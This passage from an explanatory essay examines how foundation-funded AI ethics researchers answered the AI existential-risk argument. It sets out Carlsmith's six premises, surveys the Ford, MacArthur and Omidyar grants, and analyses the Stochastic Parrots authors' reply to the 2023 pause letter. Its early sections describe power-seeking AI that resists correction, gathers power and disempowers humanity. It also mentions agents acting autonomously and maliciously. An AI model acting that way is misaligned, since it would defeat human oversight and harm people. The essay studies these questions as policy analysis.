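# How foundation-funded AI ethics researchers answered the argument for AI existential risk

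## The argument for AI existential risk and four kinds of reply

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems will cause human extinction or otherwise permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored the main scenarios in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the subject became a political issue in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on such risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures and, according to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), deeply felt criticism from many people who work on AI policy. In May, many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear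 war.

Many of the critics study the harms of AI systems already in use, and grants from the Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar foundations have paid for much of that research. These critics reject the picture of AI as a threat to human survival, but for different reasons. Some think nobody will build machines capable of posing that threat. Others have no firm view about future machines and want the money spent on people who have already lost jobs or benefits because of faulty algorithms. Still others ask who profits from the fear. An argument that settles one of these issues can be irrelevant to the others, so it helps to lay out the case for existential risk in steps before considering the replies.

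### AI ethics and AI safety

This dispute involves two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics researchers study the harms of AI systems in use, including discrimination, surveillance, and problems with labor and accountability. AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing severe harm or escaping human control. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI ethics to critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics. They trace AI safety to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose worries later researchers turned into engineering problems. Much of AI safety's direction and money also comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. Many effective altruists accept longtermism,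 the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Researchers from the two communities seldom write papers together.

The labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics" are poor guides to the work they cover. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that if AI safety means preventing harm from AI, it includes research on biased algorithms and breaches of privacy, though people in the field often treat such research as marginal. "AI ethics" is also misleading, since some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI are longtermists. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* argues that the two sides differ mainly in how likely they think it is that AI will get out of control. AI safety researchers generally expect that uncontrollable systems will become possible, while AI ethics researchers tend to put the chance near zero for the foreseeable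 future. This is a broad generalization about two loose groups, but if it is roughly right, much of the argument about money and motives rests on a disagreement about what machines will do, and one would expect the critics to address that disagreement somewhere in their texts.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The AI risk argument starts from the premise that people will build very capable AI and concludes that it may cause an existential catastrophe. Of its many versions, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a good one to compare replies with, because it divides the argument into six premises and assigns a probability to each. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy first made it public in April 2021.

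The argument rests on the idea that some things are useful for nearly any goal. A switched-off system cannot finish its task, and a system with more money, computers or influence can usually do its task better. So a capable system whose goals differ from what people want may have reason to resist correction and gather power, even without malice toward humans. Writers on the subject call this tendency instrumental convergence.

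Carlsmith's premises concern what he calls APS systems, which have three properties and need not be conscious. They have advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They plan as agents, meaning that they use a model of the world to make and carry out plans toward objectives. And they have strategic awareness, meaning that this model represents fairly accurately what they would gain by having power over people.

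Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied. The last column gives the median answers of superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, whom the company Good Judgment recruited to review the report. Carlsmith published their figures in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. His employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for the exercise.

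| By 2070: | Carlsmith, 2021 | Carlsmith's running product | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% |
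| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| 5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith gives reasons for and against most steps. He expects incentives to build systems that plan and are aware, because these abilities are useful for many jobs that people want done, but he allows that collections of narrow, specialized systems might do those jobs instead. His case for the third premise, about the difficulty of alignment (making a system's goals match what people intend), rests on how machine learning works. Developers search for a system that scores well on some measure of behavior, and do not directly choose or understand the goals it ends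 up with. But training could select hard against visible power-seeking, testing would catch many failures, and companies would have reason to fear lawsuits and regulators. He expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings before anything on the scale of the fourth premise. He also sees a very large gap between a trillion dollars of damage, which he likens to six Hurricane Katrinas, and the end of human control over the world.

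The first five premises are technical in that they concern what AI systems will be able to do, what they will aim at, or whether people can control them. People who aren't engineers can dispute them too. Whether a government would shut down a dangerous system in time, for example, is a question about institutions that bears directly on the fourth and fifth premises. The claim about incentives is partly economic, but Carlsmith's doubts about it concern which tasks need a planning agent. He calls the sixth premise, by contrast, largely a question of philosophy and ethics, since it concerns how bad it would be if people permanently lost power to machines with goals of their own.

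The superforecasters' figures show how a premise-by-premise answer can locate a disagreement. They thought APS systems were more likely than Carlsmith did and safe ones harder to build, yet they put the overall risk at 1%. (Multiplying their medians gives only about 0.2%.) Nearly all of their disagreement with him concerns what happens after deployment. A critic who wanted to build on their answer would do better to argue that failures would not spread, or that people would stop them, than to argue that powerful AI is a fantasy.

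Carlsmith asks readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. With low and high guesses for each premise, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The 5% is a lower bound even for this kind of catastrophe, because power-seeking systems could cause one without every premise being true. Splitting the argument into many premises may also lower the estimate, if people are reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability. A reader of the draft, commenting on the forum post *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai*, thought 95% was an awful lot of confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Carlsmith also gives reasons his estimate may be too high. He is generally suspicious of stories this specific about the future, and his friends and colleagues are heavily selected for worry about AI.

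Carlsmith's own estimate had risen to over 10% by May 2022. In late 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* of a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy the future of the human species. He gave no date or breakdown for the later figure, so it doesn't show which premise he now finds more likely.

Two terms in this debate have more than one meaning. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" broadly, for any event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity, which can include a world where people survive but are disempowered. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, prefer to use the term mainly for extinction, because most of the public debate is about extinction. The broad sense is the one that fits Carlsmith's argument. Artificial general intelligence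 (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defined it much more narrowly for a survey, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Carlsmith's premises do not use the term. An APS system needs to excel only at some tasks that bring power, so a proof that "general intelligence" is a muddled idea would not refute his first premise unless it also covered those abilities.

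### What a reply can be about

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, listed more than thirty objections to worrying about AI under six headings, including priorities, technical issues, ethics and bias. The catalog is useful, but Yampolskiy is hostile to the skeptics. He likens them to people who deny climate change, and he prejudges some of their arguments by using headings such as "biased objections". Some of the sorting is also odd. The objection that no obvious path leads from current AI to AGI appears under priorities, though it is about what AI systems will be able to do.

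Sorting replies by their subject is more even-handed. A *technical objection* gives a reason to think a technical premise is false or less probable. Blake Richards and co-authors argued in 2023, for example, that a superintelligent system would have reason to preserve people because it would depend on them for energy and computer chips. An *objection to priorities* is that money, attention or law should address present harms first, whether or not the premises are true. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, for example, has urged people to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy.

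A *political objection* concerns who gains power or profit when people believe the argument. For example, the journal *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that talk of doomsday lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate on regulation. Swoboda and colleagues collect all three of these examples to criticize the arguments behind them. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute. Finally, an *objection from origins* concerns the ideas, people or money from which the argument came. The best-known comes from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who, according to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), trace talk of existential risk to a bundle of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

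Real texts mix these kinds of reply freely. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the popular complaint that existential risk is a distraction, and found that it draws a conclusion about priorities, concerning neglected harms, from political premises about corporate hype and the influence of executives. Technical doubts often underlie such complaints as well. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he wrote to, and found that people who thought catastrophic risks overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. The sample was small and self-selected, so the percentages matter less than the pattern, which is what one would expect if many people put present harms first partly because they have already decided that the machines will be harmless. 42% of Field's respondents also agreed with the statement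 "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which combines a forecast with a judgment about priorities.

### When a passage engages a premise

A passage counts as a technical objection if it identifies a technical premise and gives a reason to think that premise false or less likely. It need not mention Carlsmith or use his wording. The reason need not be a good one, because the test is only whether the other side has something to answer.

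Calling the whole subject science fiction fails, because it picks out no premise. So does the bare remark that today's systems could not take over the world. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report reached that conclusion about current systems, and every one of Carlsmith's premises is compatible with it, since they concern what may exist by 2070. The remark would pass if someone added a reason why a particular missing ability, such as planning over long periods or evading oversight, will stay missing. (Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, which makes such a reason harder to find than it was in 2021.)

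Complaints about poor evidence are harder to classify, because criticizing a bad argument for a premise engages the premise only if it depends on that argument. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. One author, for example, stipulated that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Anyone whom that paper convinced that AI will seek power should now be less confident of it. But Carlsmith argues that AI would seek power because power is useful for almost any plan, so the criticism does not apply to his version of the argument.

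The arithmetic makes the difference between the kinds of reply easy to see. Suppose a critic gives good reasons to halve Carlsmith's first premise, from 65% to 32.5%, and nothing else changes. The result halves too, from 5.1% to about 2.6%. Halving any other premise would do the same. (The other figures might move as well: if progress is slow, researchers have longer to learn how to build safe systems.)

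Now suppose the critic shows instead that the head of an AI company grows richer when people fear AI. No factor in the product depends on who believes the argument, so none changes directly. But the discovery matters to anyone who took the executive's word. A reader who raised her own estimate of the risk from 2% to 5% because the executive sounded sure now has reason to move back toward 2%, though not to zero. Someone who reached 5% by working through the premises has no reason to change the estimate. The same reasoning applies to Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic in 2025 and wrote openly about the risk that pay and company shares would distort his judgment. That risk gives his readers reason to trust his bare numbers somewhat less and to check his arguments.

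The other three kinds of reply are no worse for answering different questions, which are often more practical. A foundation with ten million dollars to give needs to know what the money would change. It could accept Carlsmith's 5% estimate and still fund work on biased policing if it saw no way for its grants to lower the risk. A legislator deciding whom to invite to a hearing has good reason to ask which companies would gain from the proposed rules. Criticism of longtermism can change how much weight a person gives to the far future, and therefore how they judge the sixth premise and how much they think is worth spending on prevention. But a 5% chance that people now alive will lose all control over their world would alarm someone who had never heard of longtermism.

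The rule about interested parties also applies to the critics. A critic's funding is a reason to look harder at claims that a reader would otherwise take on trust, but it does not affect whether an argument about energy supplies or computer chips is correct.

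## What the Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar foundations paid for

The Ford Foundation, which has an endowment of $16 billion, concentrates on inequality. The MacArthur Foundation is best known for its "genius grants" to individuals. Omidyar Network, which the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam set up in 2004, invests in companies and gives to nonprofits. The sums they jointly announced grew from $27 million in 2017 to $500 million in 2025. The larger figures are pledges that include each foundation's own grantmaking, and it is hard to tell how much of that grantmaking would have happened anyway.

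### The 2017 fund and the launch of DAIR

In January 2017, Omidyar Network and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, each committed $10 million to a new Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and local communities, committed $5 million. The Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta each committed $1 million. The donors wanted social scientists, philosophers, faith leaders and lawyers to have a say in AI alongside engineers. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) lists questions the fund might address, including what controls would "minimize AI's potential harm to society and maximize its benefits", which is broad enough to cover anything from a biased loan decision to a global catastrophe.

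According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*, nine organizations shared the first round of grants. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab received $5.9 million of the $7.6 million. The two centers began with work on the quality of media and information, social and criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles.

Ford and MacArthur were not among that fund's named donors, but both helped the computer scientist Timnit Gebru start the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021. Gebru had co-led Google's Ethical AI team until a year earlier, when, she says, Google fired her, which the company disputes. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) names the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations as the other funders and gives no amounts. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru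 debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* put the starting money at $3.7 million and included the Rockefeller Foundation among the donors. Rockefeller's share was probably the grant of nearly $200,000 listed in its *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022), to help DAIR document harms to marginalized groups and produce more accessible research.

The presidents of Ford and MacArthur gave similar reasons for their support. Darren Walker of Ford hoped that independent research would help technology "challenge inequality", and John Palfrey of MacArthur praised Gebru's plan "to examine and mitigate AI harms", which he said included racism and other discrimination. In the same announcement, Gebru complained that people had come to see AI as superhuman and therefore "both inevitable and beyond our control", so the funders had some idea of what she thought about claims of superhuman machines. Her remark isn't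 a technical objection to those claims, though, because it gives no reason to think that people will keep control of more capable systems.

### The $200 million pledge

On November 1, 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations would put more than $200 million toward AI in the public interest. The ten were Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations, the Mozilla, Kapor, Packard and Heising-Simons foundations, Democracy Fund and the Wallace Global Fund. They aimed to protect democracy and rights, use AI for the public good, strengthen workers' position, make AI companies more transparent and accountable, and support international rules.

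Much of this was probably not new money. The Ford Foundation described the group as "collectively contributing" the sum and gave as examples "ongoing work" that "builds on years of investment". Beasley (2023) reported in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* that the coalition would invest at least $200 million, but also that its members had already invested that much and had not said how much more would follow. The second version fits Ford's wording better. Ford's announcement lists no individual grants, so readers can't check the total.

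In December 2023, Omidyar Network announced $30 million for work on generative AI. *Philanthropists offer $30M for more inclusive AI* (Axios, 2023) called this the first of the coalition's cash "out the door" and described its purpose as putting immediate AI risks ahead of existential ones. None of the other announcements makes that ranking explicitly. Omidyar had commissioned focus groups to help it choose projects, and the participants wanted racial bias, deepfakes and the protection of intellectual property to come before existential risk. Their answers are useful to a funder that wants to know what the public cares about, but they aren't evidence about which dangers are real.

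The money went to practical work. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American labor federation, was to bring workers' experiences of AI to Congress and state legislatures. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for flaws, was to expand its audits. The Economic Security Project and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator were to draft policies, including proposals for publicly owned alternatives to commercial AI.

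### Humanity AI

The largest pledge came in October 2025, when ten foundations launched Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. According to Associated Press' *Foundations want to curb AI developers’ influence with $500 million* (2025), they wanted to reduce the influence of AI's wealthy developers on how the technology evolves. Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar, Kapor, Mozilla and Packard had also taken part in the 2023 pledge, while the Doris Duke, Lumina and Mellon foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment were new. The MacArthur Foundation listed five priorities: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. The examples given for security were driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending, not catastrophic risks.

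The partners put some of the money into a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. They spend the rest on "aligned" grants, which each foundation makes from its own portfolio in one or more of the five areas.

MacArthur announced $10 million in aligned grants in February 2026. According to the foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*, the AI Now Institute, which does policy research on the AI industry, received $2 million "to help scale the organization's work on national security and AI". The Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics each received $2 million, and New America, the Pulitzer Center and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth each received $1 million. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group and Data & Society each received $500,000. Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, got its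 grant for work on civic engagement and public conversations about AI.

The pooled fund made its first grants, worth $8 million, in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* gives the full list. Ten organizations received $500,000 each:

- AI Now, for policy research on accountability for AI's effects on labor, climate and government
- DAIR, to connect "community-driven researchers" who would build grassroots knowledge and power
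- the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, the Council on Foreign Relations, Kinfolk Tech, the Partnership on AI, the Pulitzer Center, Student Defense and TechEquity, for purposes that range from civil rights advocacy to guidance for under-resourced colleges

The other $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society that will start with discussions in public libraries about how communities can have a voice in AI. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) names only seven of the ten organizations and leaves out DAIR, but it presents the seven as examples, so the omission probably means little.

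The "$18 million" in both headlines includes $10 million for an open call that had not yet begun. Humanity AI (2026) opened it on September 10 with a deadline of October 21, and had apparently announced no awards by early December. The call covers education, labor and culture but not democracy or security. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) sets grants at $75,000 to $1 million, requires communities to lead the work, and excludes proposals that consist mainly of research. Studies of whether people could lose control of AI are therefore ineligible, including papers arguing that they could not.

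| Date | Announcement | Amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | $27 million | A new fund with five named donors |
| December 2021 | Launch of DAIR | $3.7 million | Grants to a new organization |
| November 2023 | Ten-foundation pledge | Over $200 million | Past and current grants, plus an unknown amount of new money |
| December 2023 | Omidyar Network's generative AI grants | $30 million | Part of the 2023 pledge |
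| October 2025 | Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Pooled and aligned grants, mostly still to come |
| February 2026 | MacArthur's aligned grants | $10 million | Eight grants in support of Humanity AI |
| May 2026 | First pooled grants | $8 million | Ten grants and AI Civics, part of Humanity AI |
| September 2026 | Open call | $10 million | Part of Humanity AI, no known recipients yet |

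Adding up the amounts would count some dollars twice. The partners call the $500 million "new investments", but published no baseline, and an aligned grant can go to an organization the foundation already supports. For example, MacArthur gave a grant to Data & Society, which lists MacArthur among its funders as far back as 2014 and had an earlier MacArthur grant due to run into 2026. MacArthur might well have renewed its support without Humanity AI. Some AI safety grants are much larger than any of these. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to a single nonprofit, Redwood Research, and a further $40 billion a year that depends on two stock market listings.

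### What the grants asked for

In their published grant purposes, the foundations did not ask any grantee to assess or rebut the AI risk argument. The closest purposes are broad enough to cover existential risk if the staff chose to work on it. Brookings is to help decision-makers "craft policies that maximize benefits while mitigating risks", and the Council on Foreign Relations is to analyze "consequential AI issues". AI Now's national security grant could also cover it, since Carlsmith's list of powerful abilities includes military strategy and hacking.

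These descriptions are a line or two each, and the contracts behind them may contain more. As far as the public record shows, the foundations neither commissioned a campaign against the idea of existential risk nor asked anyone to test it. A grantee could do everything the grant was for while dismissing the subject in a sentence or never mentioning it.

### General operating support and independence

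Ford's usual terms are even looser. Beasley reported that Ford largely gives its AI grantees general operating support for several years at a time. These grants aren't tied to a project, so they can pay for rent, salaries or research on a subject nobody had thought of when the grant began. Ford wants other funders to do the same, so that civil society groups can adapt and plan for the long term.

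This makes it hard to connect a foundation's money with particular arguments, because there is often no way to match a paper to a grant. The funder chooses an organization whose general direction it likes, and the staff decide what to write. A funder can still influence the field by choosing which organizations to support and whether to renew their grants, without anyone having to mention existential risk.

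The AI Now Institute says that it became independent in mid-2022, takes no money from companies, and is funded by foundations, whose money is in general "not earmarked to specific projects". It also denies that any funder dictates its areas of research or influences its findings. MacArthur's $2 million is a partial exception to the claim about earmarking, since it was for a named topic, though one on which AI Now was already working. The denial of influence is harder to check, and it is weak evidence either way because few research groups would admit that their funders steer them.

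Data & Society has had a wider mix of donors. Its donor list for 2013 contains only Microsoft and Microsoft's research arm, and Microsoft appears several more times up to 2017. Ford and MacArthur grants covered every year from 2014 to 2024. Omidyar Network and the 2017 AI ethics fund have also contributed. The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much the institute depends on any one donor.

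Gebru has been the most open about the pressure. In a *Guardian* article that Tech Brew quoted at DAIR's launch, she wrote that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control big philanthropy. If she spoke up and "antagonize[d] a potential funder", she would risk her colleagues' jobs as well as her own. She was writing about technology fortunes and did not accuse Ford or MacArthur of interference, but a small institute has the same reason to be careful with any foundation that pays its salaries. DAIR planned to earn some income from consulting to protect its independence, and Gebru called for dedicated government funding for independent AI research.

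### The foundations' own statements on existential risk

Omidyar Network has addressed the subject most directly. *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Technology Future* (2023) committed the organization to steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms", such as bias, disinformation, the elimination of whole occupations, and bioweapons. It also warned that by most accounts there were only two to three years left before models became too sophisticated, and too embedded in society, for people to track, manage, audit or inspect. This warning is surprisingly close to a common fear in AI safety, but it doesn't include the idea that AI systems might resist oversight because they have goals of their own.

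Mike Kubzansky, then Omidyar Network's chief executive, discussed existential risk by name in an April 2024 article. He wrote that people "shouldn't reject the potential for long-term risk", but that policymakers should deal first with biased algorithms, scams and other known harms. He called the infighting between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction "distracting and unproductive", since both groups want guardrails.

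This objection concerns priorities and does not dispute the technical premises. Kubzansky added that AI would have to improve substantially before it could have such grave effects, but Carlsmith would agree, because his first premise is about systems that nobody had yet built. Kubzansky also thought that guarding against the longer-term risks requires confronting AI in the present. This is plausible for some measures. Public oversight of AI models could help to catch both a discriminatory hiring system and a system that hides what it is doing. It is less clear how settling copyright disputes, another of his concerns, would make a power-seeking system safer.

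The MacArthur Foundation's *Countering the AI Arms Race* warned that a race for dominance in AI would deepen inequality, speed up climate change and undermine collective security, and that AI was already concentrating power. Many people who fear extinction from AI share this political objection to the race, and the 2023 pause letter was partly an attempt to slow the race.

Ford's position is less clear. Walker, then Ford's president, and the venture capitalist Hemant Taneja called the present "a perilous moment" in *AI changes everything. We need new guardrails to survive it. And soon*. Despite the word "survive" in the title, they compared AI's effects with those of the internet a generation ago, which suggests they meant upheaval rather than extinction.

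Humanity AI's partners have also attacked a story about AI, but it is mainly the industry's story of progress. Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* says that technology executives and investors present AI as inevitable and too complex for ordinary people to shape, and ask the public to trust them through the disruption. MacArthur likewise wants people to understand that "Silicon Valley's vision for AI is not inevitable", which anyone campaigning to halt AI development to prevent extinction must also believe.

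### Grants that cross the divide

The donors and grantees do not divide neatly into those who care about present harms and those who care about extinction. Hoffman, who paid for more than a third of the 2017 ethics fund, had also joined Elon Musk and others in December 2015 to create OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory (Johnson, 2017, *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics*). The Partnership on AI, which received $500,000 from Humanity AI, began as a project of Facebook, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Google, and still brings companies together with academics and campaigners.

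Some of the other grants are weaker evidence. Omidyar's 2023 funding paid for the Collective Intelligence Project's "AI Alignment Assemblies", which are democratic forums for finding out what the public wants from AI. "Alignment" is a central term in AI safety, but how to make a machine pursue the public's wishes is a separate problem. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* discusses the 2023 pause letter and the statement on extinction, so at least one of MacArthur's grantees has treated the question as worth asking, though nothing connects the article with MacArthur's grant.

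*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. The organizations behind it include the AFL-CIO's technology institute and the Economic Security Project, both of which Omidyar chose for its 2023 grants. They also include the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, and PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign on extinction risk. These groups can support the same demand for different reasons. A labor organization may want people in charge of AI to protect its members' jobs, while PauseAI may want this to prevent human extinction.

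## The Stochastic Parrots authors and the 2023 pause letter

Timnit Gebru and three co-authors presented her best-known paper in March 2021, nine months before DAIR opened. She told the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure that people at Google had asked the company's Ethical AI team what they should consider about large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what words come next. Gebru messaged Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Bender's colleague Angelina McMillan-Major joined the paper, as did Margaret Mitchell, who led the Google team with Gebru and is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

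Grants to DAIR can't explain the paper's view of language models, because the foundations funded a researcher who had already published that view. Their support may have helped her to keep defending it.

### The parrot and the octopus

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues worried about the environmental harm of training ever larger models, the prejudices in text from the web, and datasets too large for anyone to document. They also thought researchers were wasting effort on machines that only appeared to understand language. The paper doesn't discuss human extinction, but this last worry bears on the AI risk argument because it concerns what language models can do.

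The reasoning comes from linguistics, which holds that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. The text that developers feed to a language model contains only the forms, so the authors concluded that the model has no access to meaning. They were not persuaded by high scores on comprehension tests, because other researchers had shown that the systems were exploiting accidental cues in the questions. The authors called a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance), a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has seen before, using probabilities about how those forms combine.

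The theory behind this comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), an earlier paper by Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is excellent at finding patterns and eventually can predict how B will answer almost anything A writes. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

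The octopus does well at small talk, since A mainly wants company and the octopus has seen many similar exchanges. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't build the catapult or work out what it would do. A might accept a reply that the idea is great, but only because A reads a meaning into the words. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus fails because it has no earlier exchange to imitate and no knowledge of bears or sticks to reason from.

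This story supports the claim that the octopus does not know what its words mean, and the prediction that it will therefore fail when a problem is new and the answer has to work. People can argue about the first claim indefinitely because it depends on what counts as meaning, which Bender and Koller tie to what a speaker intends to communicate. They also allow that a system could learn some meaning if its training data connected words with things outside the text.

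"Stochastic Parrots" (2021) also denied that a language model's output is grounded in "any model of the world". This bears on Carlsmith's first premise, the technical claim that people will be able to build systems that use a model of the world to make and carry out plans. If language models have no such model, and if they were the most promising route to very capable AI, then his premise is less likely to be true than the excitement about them suggests.

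### A letter that cited its critics

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, began by warning that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could do grave harm, and cited "extensive research" in support. A note lists twelve works, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Carlsmith's report and the Stochastic Parrots paper. The last was an odd choice because it describes serious risks from systems that, in its authors' view, had nothing like human intelligence. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing people meant only that they supported the sentence in question. This is a weak defense of citing Stochastic Parrots, since its authors disagreed with that sentence.

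The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed the letter for a reason that the four authors could partly share. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explained that the newest systems could trick people into believing they were talking with a human being. He probably would not have signed a year earlier, before progress sped up unexpectedly. The four authors had warned in 2021 that fluent text would fool people, but they thought this showed how easily people see a mind where there is none, whereas Bengio saw it as a sign of how fast the technology was advancing.

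The authors answered on March 31 with a statement on DAIR's website. A news story, *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, described all four as working together at DAIR, but Reuters gave Mitchell's employer as Hugging Face, an AI company, and Bender was a professor at the University of Washington. DAIR's donors therefore helped pay for the website and Gebru's job, but they did not fund all four authors.

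The table covers the statement's main sentences in order. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* opens with the first two. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* and Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quote several of the others.

| What the authors wrote | Kind of reply |
|---|---|
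| The harms of "so-called AI" are real and present, and result from what people and corporations do | Priorities |
| Regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices | Priorities |
| The letter has some good proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadow them and turn attention to "imagined" digital minds | Priorities, plus a bare denial of the technical premises |
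| These hypothetical risks are the focus of longtermism, a "dangerous ideology" | Origins |
| The ongoing harms are exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and power in the hands of a few | Priorities and political |
| The Future of Life Institute is a longtermist organization, in sympathy with a future of space colonies and trillions of digital people | Origins |
| It is dangerous to be distracted by a fantasy of utopia or apocalypse | Priorities |
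| Language that inflates what the systems can do makes people think a sentient being is behind the text | Technical, by reference to the 2021 paper |
| Such language also misattributes agency, when the builders are the ones accountable | Political |
| People should not have to adjust to what a few privileged individuals decide to build | Political |
| The race to build larger systems is a set of decisions "driven by the profit motive", not a fixed path | Political |
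| The proper concern is the practices of the companies, not imaginary digital minds | Priorities and political |

Calling the digital minds "imagined" is not a technical objection, because it gives no reason to think that nobody will build them. The authors do support their sentence about inflated language by referring readers to their 2021 paper. But that sentence goes on to deny that the systems are sentient, and Carlsmith's systems don't have to be sentient.

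The sentence about profit supports part of the AI risk argument. Carlsmith's second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build capable planning systems, and a race for profit is one. The authors argued that governments can change those incentives. Most of the people who signed the letter presumably agreed, since it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause.

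The statement is only partly fair as an account of the letter's priorities. The Future of Life Institute also asked whether machines should flood people's information channels with propaganda and automate away all the jobs. It called for outside audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks. But the letter did not mention the workers who label data and filter hateful content, or the artists and writers whose work the companies had taken. DAIR had held an event on such harms, *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), five days before the letter came out.

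Mitchell made two further objections in interviews. She told Reuters that it was unclear what would count as "more powerful than GPT4", which is a practical problem for any pause, however large the risk. She also thought the letter's account of AI benefited the institute's supporters. PC Gamer reported that the institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about $4.2 million, and Elon Musk had signed the letter. Readers therefore have the same reason to check the institute's claims as they have to check those of DAIR, which received foundation grants.

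### *The AI Con*

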